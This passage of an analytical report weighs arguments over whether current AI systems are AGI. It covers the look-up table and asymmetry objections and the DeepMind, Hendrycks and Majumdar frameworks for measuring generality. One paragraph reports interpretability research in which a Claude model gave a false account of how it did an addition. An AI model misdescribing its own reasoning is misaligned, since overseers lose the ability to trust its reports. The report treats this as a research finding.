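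The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% and GPT-4o mini 32%. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets. A Gemini model scored 0.86 when given a site's homepage and 0.78 when given only its web address, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Most of its judgment apparently came from what it had already learned about the outlets. Most people could likewise rate a famous newspaper without reading that day's edition.

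In the second part, 50 Italian volunteers with no training in fact-checking followed the same procedure as a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. The comparison covered 27 Italian sites.

Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave weight to whether a site disclosed its owners and funders, which the volunteers often ranked last. The volunteers put more weight on emotional language and professional writing. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers trusted.

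This shows that models and people can weigh evidence differently, but it doesn't show that the models' way is worse. The volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, while the agents caught every unreliable site and used a criterion that professional fact-checkers also use. (The agents' success is less impressive than it sounds, since they rejected a lot of reliable sites as well.)

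The study also didn't directly observe how people or models think. Loru and colleagues say that putting accuracy first "likely reflects deliberative reasoning" in people, but comes from word associations in models. Their evidence about the models is indirect and includes the keywords that models gave to explain their ratings. They interpret the same ranking more generously for people than for models, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

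Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also cite the study as showing that people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment when evidence was thin, while models stayed confident. That difference would matter, because knowing when you might be wrong is a large part of being reliable. But the study's main text reports no measure of confidence, and people and models both had to give a yes-or-no verdict.

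### The look-up table

The classic defence of the third premise is the thought experiment that Tim Maudlin used against Chen and colleagues. It is usually credited to the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block imagines a machine that holds an hour-long conversation by typed message. A person can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour, so a huge team could list every string in which one party's replies are sensible and record them all on tape. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. The machine would converse perfectly well, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever thing it says.

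Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into his game against the other, so he looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this argument, replying that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if Block is right, the example may not apply to language models. Block says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. The example's relevance therefore depends on whether a model is more like the tape or such a machine.

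A complete tape is far too large to exist, but a model could hold part of one. If a model used a trillion 16-bit weights entirely to store the tape, it could hold about 12 billion entries of 100 words each. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10^400 possible conversations of that length with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10^100. The stored entries might cover many common questions, but the chance that they included the answer to a truly new one would be practically zero.

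The same paper proposes a measure that separates lookup tables from methods. It divides the number of inputs a system can handle, expressed in bits, by the number of bits needed to store the system. For example, a table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers covers 10^20 inputs, or about 66 bits, but takes up around 3.5 × 10^21 bits, so it scores about 2 × 10^-20. A short program that adds by carrying digits might take up 1,000 bits and score about 0.07. Nobody would call the adding program generally intelligent, so a high score shows only that a system does something better than looking up answers.

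A more realistic worry, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, is that models memorise many answers and adapt them to new questions with shallow rules of thumb. This would fit in memory, and GPT-4's results on old programming problems suggest it is partly true. But training can also replace memorised answers with a method. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment in which a network learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network first memorised sums, then developed a general method for working them out, and later lost the memorised ones. That network was far smaller than a chatbot, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes evidence that large models can store individual training examples as well as general features. A model probably relies more on memorised answers for some tasks than for others.

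### The asymmetry argument

In a second letter in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), Alfredo Vannacci objects to treating people and models as black boxes that we judge by their outputs. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, and we built the concept of intelligence from it. We don't fully understand how the mind works, so when a person behaves intelligently, we have no other explanation to compete with intelligence. But engineers designed language models, and we know that they work by predicting the next token through statistical optimisation. Vannacci thinks that this already explains what models do, so we have no reason to infer intelligence as well. In a longer essay in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci adds that a system isn't mysterious in principle just because it is too complex for anyone to trace each step.

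Maudlin makes a similar point on Daily Nous with an example about fruit. A quick look is normally enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but you would want to check more carefully if you knew that many people had spent a long time making convincing fakes.

This is a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person. But Vannacci's stronger claim, that the known mechanism leaves nothing for intelligence to explain, has two problems.

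Knowing what training rewarded does not tell us what the model learned. If a school grades students only on exam results, one student might memorise past answers while another learns the subject. The grading system explains why both studied, but not how either solves a new problem. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and a colleague, describes a model as taking a random walk through a vast graph of possible word sequences. This can be a correct description of the output, but it also leaves open how the model calculates where to step next, which is where any reasoning would be.

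Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only with evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour. Every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism, so it is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard. People might not meet it either. If neuroscientists completely explained the brain, we would presumably say that they had discovered how intelligence works, not that people lack it.

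Researchers can also look inside models to see what they learned. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced the internal steps of one of its Claude models as it wrote a rhyming couplet. Before starting the second line, the model activated possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", and then wrote a line that led to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, cites this work as a sign that models plan ahead. The model still produced one token at a time, but "predicting the next token" describes very poorly how it chose them.

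The same research also gives the critics some support. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once, one to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to find the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. So the model had a real method and not just a stored answer, but the method was unusual and its explanation was wrong. This is good evidence for the third premise, that the same answers can come from different processes, and a reason not to trust models' accounts of their own reasoning.

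### Objections that test results can answer

Some objections name something that models supposedly cannot do, so later models can prove them wrong. Several did so during 2026.

| Claimed shortcoming | Who raised it | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail on unfamiliar tasks | Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus | GPT-6 Astra did very well on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| They struggle with long tasks | Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus | Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
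| They solve open mathematics problems that may be merely obscure | Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus | An internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem |
| They score only 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam | A commenter at Leiter Reports | GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, with tools |

The critics' complaint that models are unreliable has held up better. A high average score doesn't show that a model will get the same question right when someone rewords it, and Astra still failed more than half of the tasks in AutomationBench. Their complaint that models lack lasting goals is about autonomy, and the question of whether the mathematical results contain new ideas is about creativity.

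Brian Leiter, the philosopher who runs the blog, says there that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide partly for reasons of policy or politics, but their written opinions mention only the law. A model that learns from those opinions isn't exposed to the other reasons. Another commenter replies that developers could train models in other ways, such as by trial and error in simulated cases. Researchers could test this by comparing models' decisions with judges' decisions in new cases. The same problem could affect any job in which people leave their real reasons out of the documents they write.

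### Objections that no behaviour could answer

Other objections would hold no matter how well a model performed. At Daily Nous, a reader asked Maudlin whether good enough results alone could ever show that a system very unlike a human was intelligent. Maudlin answered, "No, of course not." Other evidence could still help settle the question, since Maudlin cares about how a system produces its answers, and we can learn something about that from research like Anthropic's.

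Quattrociocchi goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, comparing a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. He says that a model cannot form beliefs or represent truth, and that it only reproduces patterns in language even when it seems to reason about causes. The comparison is a good reason not to trust a model with a physical examination. But if the doctor's diagnoses were as accurate as anyone's, including for rare diseases and unusual patients, it would be hard to say what the doctor lacked that mattered to the diagnosis.

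The writer and AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular. Developers have trained models to produce the outward signs of thought, so those signs are no longer good evidence of it. Testers can partly address this with new tasks that developers did not train for. But Salvaggio also thinks a model that passes a law exam only behaves "as if it knows the law", and no exam could show otherwise.

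Salvaggio makes an exception for programming. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can. This exception is broad, because many definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, are about getting work done. It matters less for jobs like comforting a lonely person, because Salvaggio thinks a machine can say comforting words but can't keep someone company.

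## The case for measuring generality by degrees

Some researchers want to describe which abilities an AI system has, and how good it is at each compared with people, rather than ask whether AGI has arrived. A teacher might describe a child's reading in the same way, by saying that he reads simple stories well but gets lost in a newspaper.

### Levels of performance and generality

A group at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed the first major scheme of this kind in 2023. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) compared nine definitions and concluded that both performance and generality matter. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The group agrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth is crucial, but replies that being able to write code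 or do mathematics counts for little if the answers aren't reliable.

The two measures form a grid, with examples that the group itself calls approximate:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Online workers doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
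| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. From level 2 up, that group includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate people.

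A general system's level depends on the standard it reaches on *most* mental tasks, not on its average. Suppose a system beats 99% of skilled adults on 60 of 100 tasks, but only 20% on the other 40. Its average percentile would be about 67, but it would count as only "Emerging" if "most" meant 90 of the 100 tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high, but below 100% because people are inconsistent too.

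"Levels of AGI" rated the best language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple programming. But it rated them as still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right, and therefore as "Emerging AGI" overall.

A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but did not update this rating. It kept the 2023 examples and the statement that no public system had reached Competent AGI. The rating is now a poor guide to current models, since mathematics was one of the main weaknesses in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Still, DeepMind's leaders don't seem to think that AGI is here. When Google and DeepMind opened a research institute on 16 September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*), Legg and two colleagues introduced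 it on the DeepMind Institute website with the words "As we near AGI". Jensen Huang had said earlier that month that AGI had arrived.

Astra's level is hard to work out from its published scores, because most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a system completes, while the levels require a comparison with skilled adults. Astra's score on AutomationBench, for example, could be better or worse than a typical office worker's. Morris and colleagues defined the levels but chose not to offer a benchmark for them, because they thought that choosing the tasks was very complex and needed people from many fields and organisations. They wanted testers to keep adding new tasks, including open-ended ones that a person has to judge.

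The vocabulary is useful by itself, because people who seem to disagree about AGI may just mean different levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional. Someone using the first definition could say that AGI arrived in 2023, and someone using the second could say that it hasn't arrived, even if they agree about what every model can do. DeepMind's own vocabulary has kept changing. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report, a later DeepMind paper by Legg, Marcus Hutter and others describes three levels: AGI, artificial superintelligence and "universal AI".

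### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave models a score. It defines an AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and a score of 100% means that a system meets this definition. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, so at least one prominent critic of current models thinks this kind of measurement is worthwhile.

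The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the basis of most major clinical intelligence tests. For over a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and studied which results rise and fall together. People who know a lot of history, for example, usually know a lot of science too, so psychologists infer a broad ability, general knowledge, behind both. CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top, several broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones below those.

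Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each. This is how GPT-5 reached its total in 2025, with GPT-4 for comparison:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5's running total | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 19 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 29 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 36 | Finding hidden rules (2), adapting when a rule changes (1) |
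| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 40 | Images and video (3), sound (2), combining the two (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 40 | Everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 44 | Hallucinations (4), producing ideas quickly (2) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 48 | Perception (2), visual reasoning (2), image and video generation (1), scanning (1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 54 | Speech sounds (1), voice (1), rhythm (1), music (1) |
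| Speed | 3 | 3 | 57 | Seven of the ten speed tests (7) |

Graders award the points by hand, using existing tests where good ones exist. A model earns science points by getting the top mark in American school exams in physics, chemistry or biology. To test whether it can work out hidden rules, graders use Raven's matrices, puzzles that ask what belongs in the empty corner of a grid of shapes. They give the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. Each version earns 1 point from the 50th percentile of human scores or 2 points from the 90th, for a maximum of 4.

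The tests of memory storage are easy for people. A grader might show the model a phone number, tell it a 3,000-word story or teach it a cipher with a made-up name. After the model has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the grader opens a new session and asks for the number, the plot or a message in the cipher. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and think it may be the biggest obstacle to AGI.

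That zero may depend partly on the rules. Graders have to switch off external tools such as internet search, but it's unclear from the rules whether a file of the model's own notes counts as one. An agent with such a file could easily repeat a phone number two days later. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably discount this, because they describe similar workarounds as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. Their main example is feeding a model a huge amount of text in every session because it retains nothing from the last one. They say this is expensive and stops working when a task needs weeks of background.

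A good part of the rise from 27 to 57 reflects new kinds of input and output rather than better thinking. GPT-4, as scored, could not handle images or sound at all, and at least 12 of the 30 extra points came from tests that require one or the other. Strict pass marks can also hide real progress. To earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, a model must give false answers less than 5% of the time on a test of short factual questions, without looking anything up. A model that cut its rate of false answers from 50% to 6% would still get none of those points.

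The total depends on the weights too, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If memory storage were left out, it would score 63%. They chose equal weights because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI, and they recommend publishing the cognitive profile (the separate scores for each ability) along with the total. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would still be badly impaired.

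A score of 100% is also much harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks on Raven's matrices require a score in the top tenth, so nine people in ten would lose points on that test alone. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything they test, not just anyone with a college degree. Chen and colleagues would object that an ordinary person has general intelligence but would score below 100%.

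In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is for a model from 2025 and is probably too low for the best current models. For example, GPT-5 got no point for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting game where the player has to work out the sorting rule and the rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues say this test is related to ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in those games. If Astra can also sort the cards, that would add only 1 point out of 100 to its score.

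### Comparing models with a sample of people

DeepMind published a more detailed plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), among them Morris and Legg, argue that earlier attempts, including the 100-point score, leave out parts of human thinking and don't compare models with people rigorously enough.

They divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing about your own thinking, such as how likely you are to be wrong. Executive functions include planning, resisting habits and switching between approaches. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the building blocks.

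Their procedure has three steps:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that no developer can train on them, vary the format and difficulty, and have an outside party check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample reflects the population's make-up, but everyone in it has finished secondary school or the equivalent.
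3. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of people that the system beats.

This produces a profile of scores rather than a total. If a system beat 95% of people at reasoning, 80% at memory and 30% at social cognition, Burnell and colleagues would say that it has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks, despite its strong reasoning. A system above the median in all ten faculties could match at least half the sample. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains every human ability.

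These percentiles don't mean the same thing as the ones in the levels scheme, because the comparison groups differ. A mediocre translator of Finnish would be around the 99th percentile in a sample of American adults, since hardly any of them know Finnish, but might be at the 20th among people who can translate it.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method only with hypothetical systems. They think existing tests are too weak in several areas and that too many of the good ones are public. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google announced a $200,000 contest for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on 1 June 2026. Even if the entries are excellent, someone would still have to test a large sample of people to produce a profile.

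In November 2026 DeepMind released a different benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, which uses 544 prompts to test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This addresses a problem Burnell and colleagues raise, that a model's performance can vary a lot when it repeats the same task. But the benchmark measures reliability on easy questions and doesn't give scores for the ten faculties.

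### Where the four criteria fit

All three schemes measure universality, mostly through mental tasks. Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills and Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out, but Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation. The schemes handle the other three criteria in different ways:

| Scheme | Universality | Autonomy | Creativity | Learning |
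|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One side of the grid | A separate scale | One of many things a benchmark should test | Essential |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The total for ten domains | No score, apart from 1 point for planning | Parts of other domains, especially producing ideas quickly | 10 points for memory storage, 1 for adaptation |
| Burnell and colleagues | The profile of ten faculties | Parts of executive functions | Left out as a faculty, though several ingredients are in | A faculty, separate from memory |

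The schemes agree most about learning. Morris and colleagues consider it essential because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning, including learning by watching others and learning from rewards and punishments. They also separate learning something from remembering it later. If you know a new colleague's name on Monday but have forgotten it by Friday, that is a failure of memory rather than learning.

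These schemes differ most clearly from OpenAI's charter on autonomy, which the charter requires. Morris and colleagues argue that people might build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone, so they rate autonomy separately, as a matter of how people use a system. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely and acquire its own resources, and which could arrive before or after AGI. Their planning tasks are also short. In one, the model plans a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights, which doesn't test whether it could run a project for that long. Burnell and colleagues come closest to the stronger sense of autonomy, because their executive functions include setting goals as well as keeping to them. But they treat what a system tends to do as a separate subject from what it can do. A system could therefore do very well on any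 of these schemes without ever starting anything unprompted, like Chen and colleagues' oracle.

Burnell and colleagues left out creativity for two reasons. They accept the usual definition, but point out that quality is subjective and varies between fields, especially when the work is unlike anything before it. They also suggest that novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. Instead, they test some of the ingredients of creativity, including mental flexibility, knowledge of the world, and the ability to come up with new scientific hypotheses and experiments.

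Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar approach. In their fluency tests, a model has to list as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute, or as many ways as possible to get a reluctant child to school. Graders compare the number and originality of its answers with what people produce.

This is reasonable if the aim is a test that different graders would score the same way, but it measures only part of creativity. Someone could list 40 uses for a pencil without having a good idea. Mental flexibility helps a novelist, but a flexibility score doesn't measure whether the novel is good. A high score on one of these schemes is therefore weak evidence that a system is creative in the full sense.

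### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists developed most of these tests for people, and the same test can measure something different in a machine. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. In one working-memory test, for example, the test-taker repeats a short list of words and numbers in order. A person has to hold the list in mind, but a language model only has to copy it from its input.

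GPT-4's scores are good evidence of this problem. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, so psychologists can learn a lot about someone from a short set of puzzles. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for reasoning and 8 out of 10 for general knowledge, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Psychologists found the broad abilities of CHC theory by studying which test scores correlate in people. If different scores correlate in machines, the ten domains may not be the right way to divide a machine's abilities.

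All three research groups know this. Morris and colleagues warned that many psychological tests may be unsuitable for computers and need checking first. They prefer realistic tasks that people value, even if those are harder to score. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the links between human abilities may not hold for AI. This is one reason they give reasoning the same weight as every other ability and treat Raven's matrices as a test of abstract reasoning, not overall intelligence. They also keep their own Raven's puzzles private and advise graders to reword questions in case a model has memorised the answers. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will not matter in machines, and point out that machines have abilities no person has, such as sensing distance with lasers.

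Private tasks and rewording protect well against memorised answers, but they don't help much in judging how far a result applies beyond the test. A person who can plan the 14-day trip can probably also plan a wedding, because the two skills usually go together in people. Researchers would have to show that this is also true of models, for example by profiling many models and checking whether their planning scores predict success on long projects. Burnell and colleagues say that this kind of work still needs doing, and that developers should also test a system on the actual job before relying on it.

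The two groups that list separate abilities also disagree about speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10 points, and GPT-5 lost 7 of them. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed but don't count it as a faculty, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This seems right, because a model could gain some of those points by running on faster chips, which would hardly make it more intelligent.

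Testers also have to decide whether to measure a model alone or with its harness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because developers often don't reveal its parts and people will use it as a whole. They admit this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test, since a system that can search the internet doesn't need to remember any history. They suggest giving the human sample the same tools.

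The choice of harness can make a very large difference to a model's score. ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. A cognitive profile of Astra could vary just as much, so anyone who publishes one will need to say which harness they used.

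## The case that the term cannot support a yes-or-no verdict

Some people think "is it AGI?" is a bad question because the answer depends on a definition that nobody has agreed on. In their view, "no" is as poorly supported as "yes", and more evidence about current models wouldn't help much.

### Too many meanings

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has repeatedly criticized the term. In January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term" and said that each of the five levels OpenAI used to track its progress would count as AGI to some people, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. Newsio (2025) reports that he told CNBC in August that it was "not a super useful term". One common definition is an AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, but the nature of work keeps changing. By September 2026, according to Information Age, Altman was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

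AGI is an odd term for OpenAI to dismiss, since it is in the company's mission and helped it raise billions, as Fortune (2025) points out. Altman still uses it, and within ten days he and two other OpenAI executives gave three different answers about whether the company had reached AGI. Huxiu reports that about a week before Greg Brockman announced the "AGI era", Altman said OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI but would have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would be willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had come 80% of the way.

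Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's charter makes a value judgement by defining AGI in terms of "economically valuable work". Wages, regulation and social priorities affect which work is economically valuable, and the definition puts productivity above things like care and ethical judgement. For example, it counts a nanny's work but not a parent's, even if they do the same things. She also objects that OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with what tools.

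Some of these problems are fixable. Some forecasters stop the target from moving by asking when AI could feasibly do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone has adopted it. The year and the percentage are arbitrary, but they don't change. Johnson's complaint about economic value is harder to fix, because people disagree about which abilities matter.

Johnson doesn't believe GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI, because she sees no definition stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it doesn't support answering "no".

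Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *The term AGI is almost useless* that the term's vagueness has become a bigger problem now that the best AI systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When AI was far from meeting any definition, the term pointed in a clear enough direction. If abilities had improved evenly, AI might also have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead they improved unevenly, so the best systems are now inside the cloud. Toner would rather talk about specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

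### An attempt at a proof

In *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), Angshul Majumdar tries to show mathematically that no system can be AGI in an absolute sense. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and tools. Given these, an agent counts as AGI if it meets nine conditions. The five core conditions require it to succeed at most tasks, adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, combine tasks it can do separately, and cope with small changes. The other four cover pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success, and obeying constraints. Creativity is not among the conditions, and autonomy means only pursuing the goals the agent receives.

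The breadth condition is the easiest to state exactly. For a task drawn at random from the mix, the agent must reach the pass mark with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof compares a mix containing only a task the agent does well with a mix containing only a task it does badly. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the answer would change between two reasonable mixes, such as the office jobs of Japan and those of Brazil.

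The second theorem is about fragility. Suppose the definition tolerates a 5% failure rate and an agent passes every task in the original mix. If a tester adds one task that the agent always fails and gives it 6% of the weight, the agent no longer qualifies, though it still would if the weight were 4%. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but the proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Only an agent that barely qualified could be disqualified by an arbitrarily small change.

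According to another theorem, an agent isn't robust if some change to the tasks makes it do noticeably worse on a share of them, however small. The proof covers only the case where the tolerated failure rate is zero.

Majumdar's last major result uses Rice's theorem, which concerns the limits of computation, to show that no program could take the description of any possible agent and always correctly determine whether that agent is AGI. Majumdar concludes that an AI can't certify itself as AGI, and that plans for self-improvement that rely on such certification don't make sense. But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every agent, so there could still be a good test for a particular agent. Similarly, no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and then quits will stop.

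Once people agree on the mix of tasks, ordinary sampling works well for estimating how often an agent fails. If an agent fails 30 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the mix, its true failure rate is very probably below 5%.

Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI depends on a choice of tasks, but he seems to go too far when he says that claims which don't specify the tasks are undefined, and that predicting a date for AGI is a category error. When someone calls a colleague a fast runner, they don't say whether they mean compared with office workers or with Olympic athletes, and their listeners usually work it out. Claims about AGI are harder to interpret, but most are vague rather than meaningless.

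### A proposed replacement

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would drop the term altogether. The group, which includes the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, thinks that a good definition of the field's goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They find that popular definitions of AGI fail at least one of these requirements:

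- Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, isn't feasible. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and no system with finite resources could do well in all of them.
- Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, matching a well-educated adult, isn't consistent. It calls human abilities general, and Goldfeder and colleagues think they are specialised.
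- OpenAI's charter definition isn't assessable, because testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

The objection about feasibility relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. For example, if every continuation of a sequence is equally likely, studying the sequence so far doesn't help you predict what comes next. A method does well only because it suits some problems better than others.

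Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialised too, using the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example. Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but programs that beat him easily aren't hard to write. They conclude that people are bad at chess, and that Carlsen seems good only because we compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

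They are probably right about the fraction, but this is mostly a dispute about the word "general". A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, and nobody thinks its name is a contradiction. A system can be general in the same way if it handles a very wide range of tasks, including ones its builders didn't plan for.

Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is AI that can adapt to beat humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, so that testers wouldn't have to check every skill separately.

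This definition puts learning at the centre, which improves on definitions that ignore it. But someone still has to decide which skills matter more. If one system learns chess in an hour and cooking in a year, and another does the reverse, which one learns faster depends on that decision. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, saying that their argument works with any of several meanings, but a tester would have to choose one.

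### Scoring the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, 2026) evaluates the definitions themselves. Its DAF-AGI framework scores a definition on whether it could settle a public dispute about whether a system is AGI. A low score doesn't mean the definition is wrong about intelligence.

The framework has five criteria, each scored as high, partial or low, and deliberately gives no total score. Aguilera Briones did not score the four-part definition, so the last column below shows this report's scores for it, based on the published rules, which are fairly easy to apply. The fourth definition in the table is by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it wasn't prepared for.

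| Criterion | What earns a high score | OpenAI's charter | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet | Four-part definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | A test or threshold that others could apply | Partial | Partial | High | High | Partial |
| Generality | Breadth fixed in advance, or success in unprepared-for conditions | Partial | High | High | High | High |
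| Clarity about autonomy | Whether it is required, and how to check | Partial | High | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Standard of comparison | Exactly which people, or what threshold | Partial | Partial | High | High | Low |
| Stability | Results stay comparable over time | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Low |

The four-part definition gets a partial score for testability because a system can clearly fail it, for example by learning nothing, but the definition has no test or pass mark. It scores well on generality because universality includes tasks the builders didn't have in mind. It requires autonomy but doesn't specify whether finishing tasks is enough or the system must also choose its own goals. It scores low for naming no comparison group and for letting anyone choose a threshold after seeing the results.

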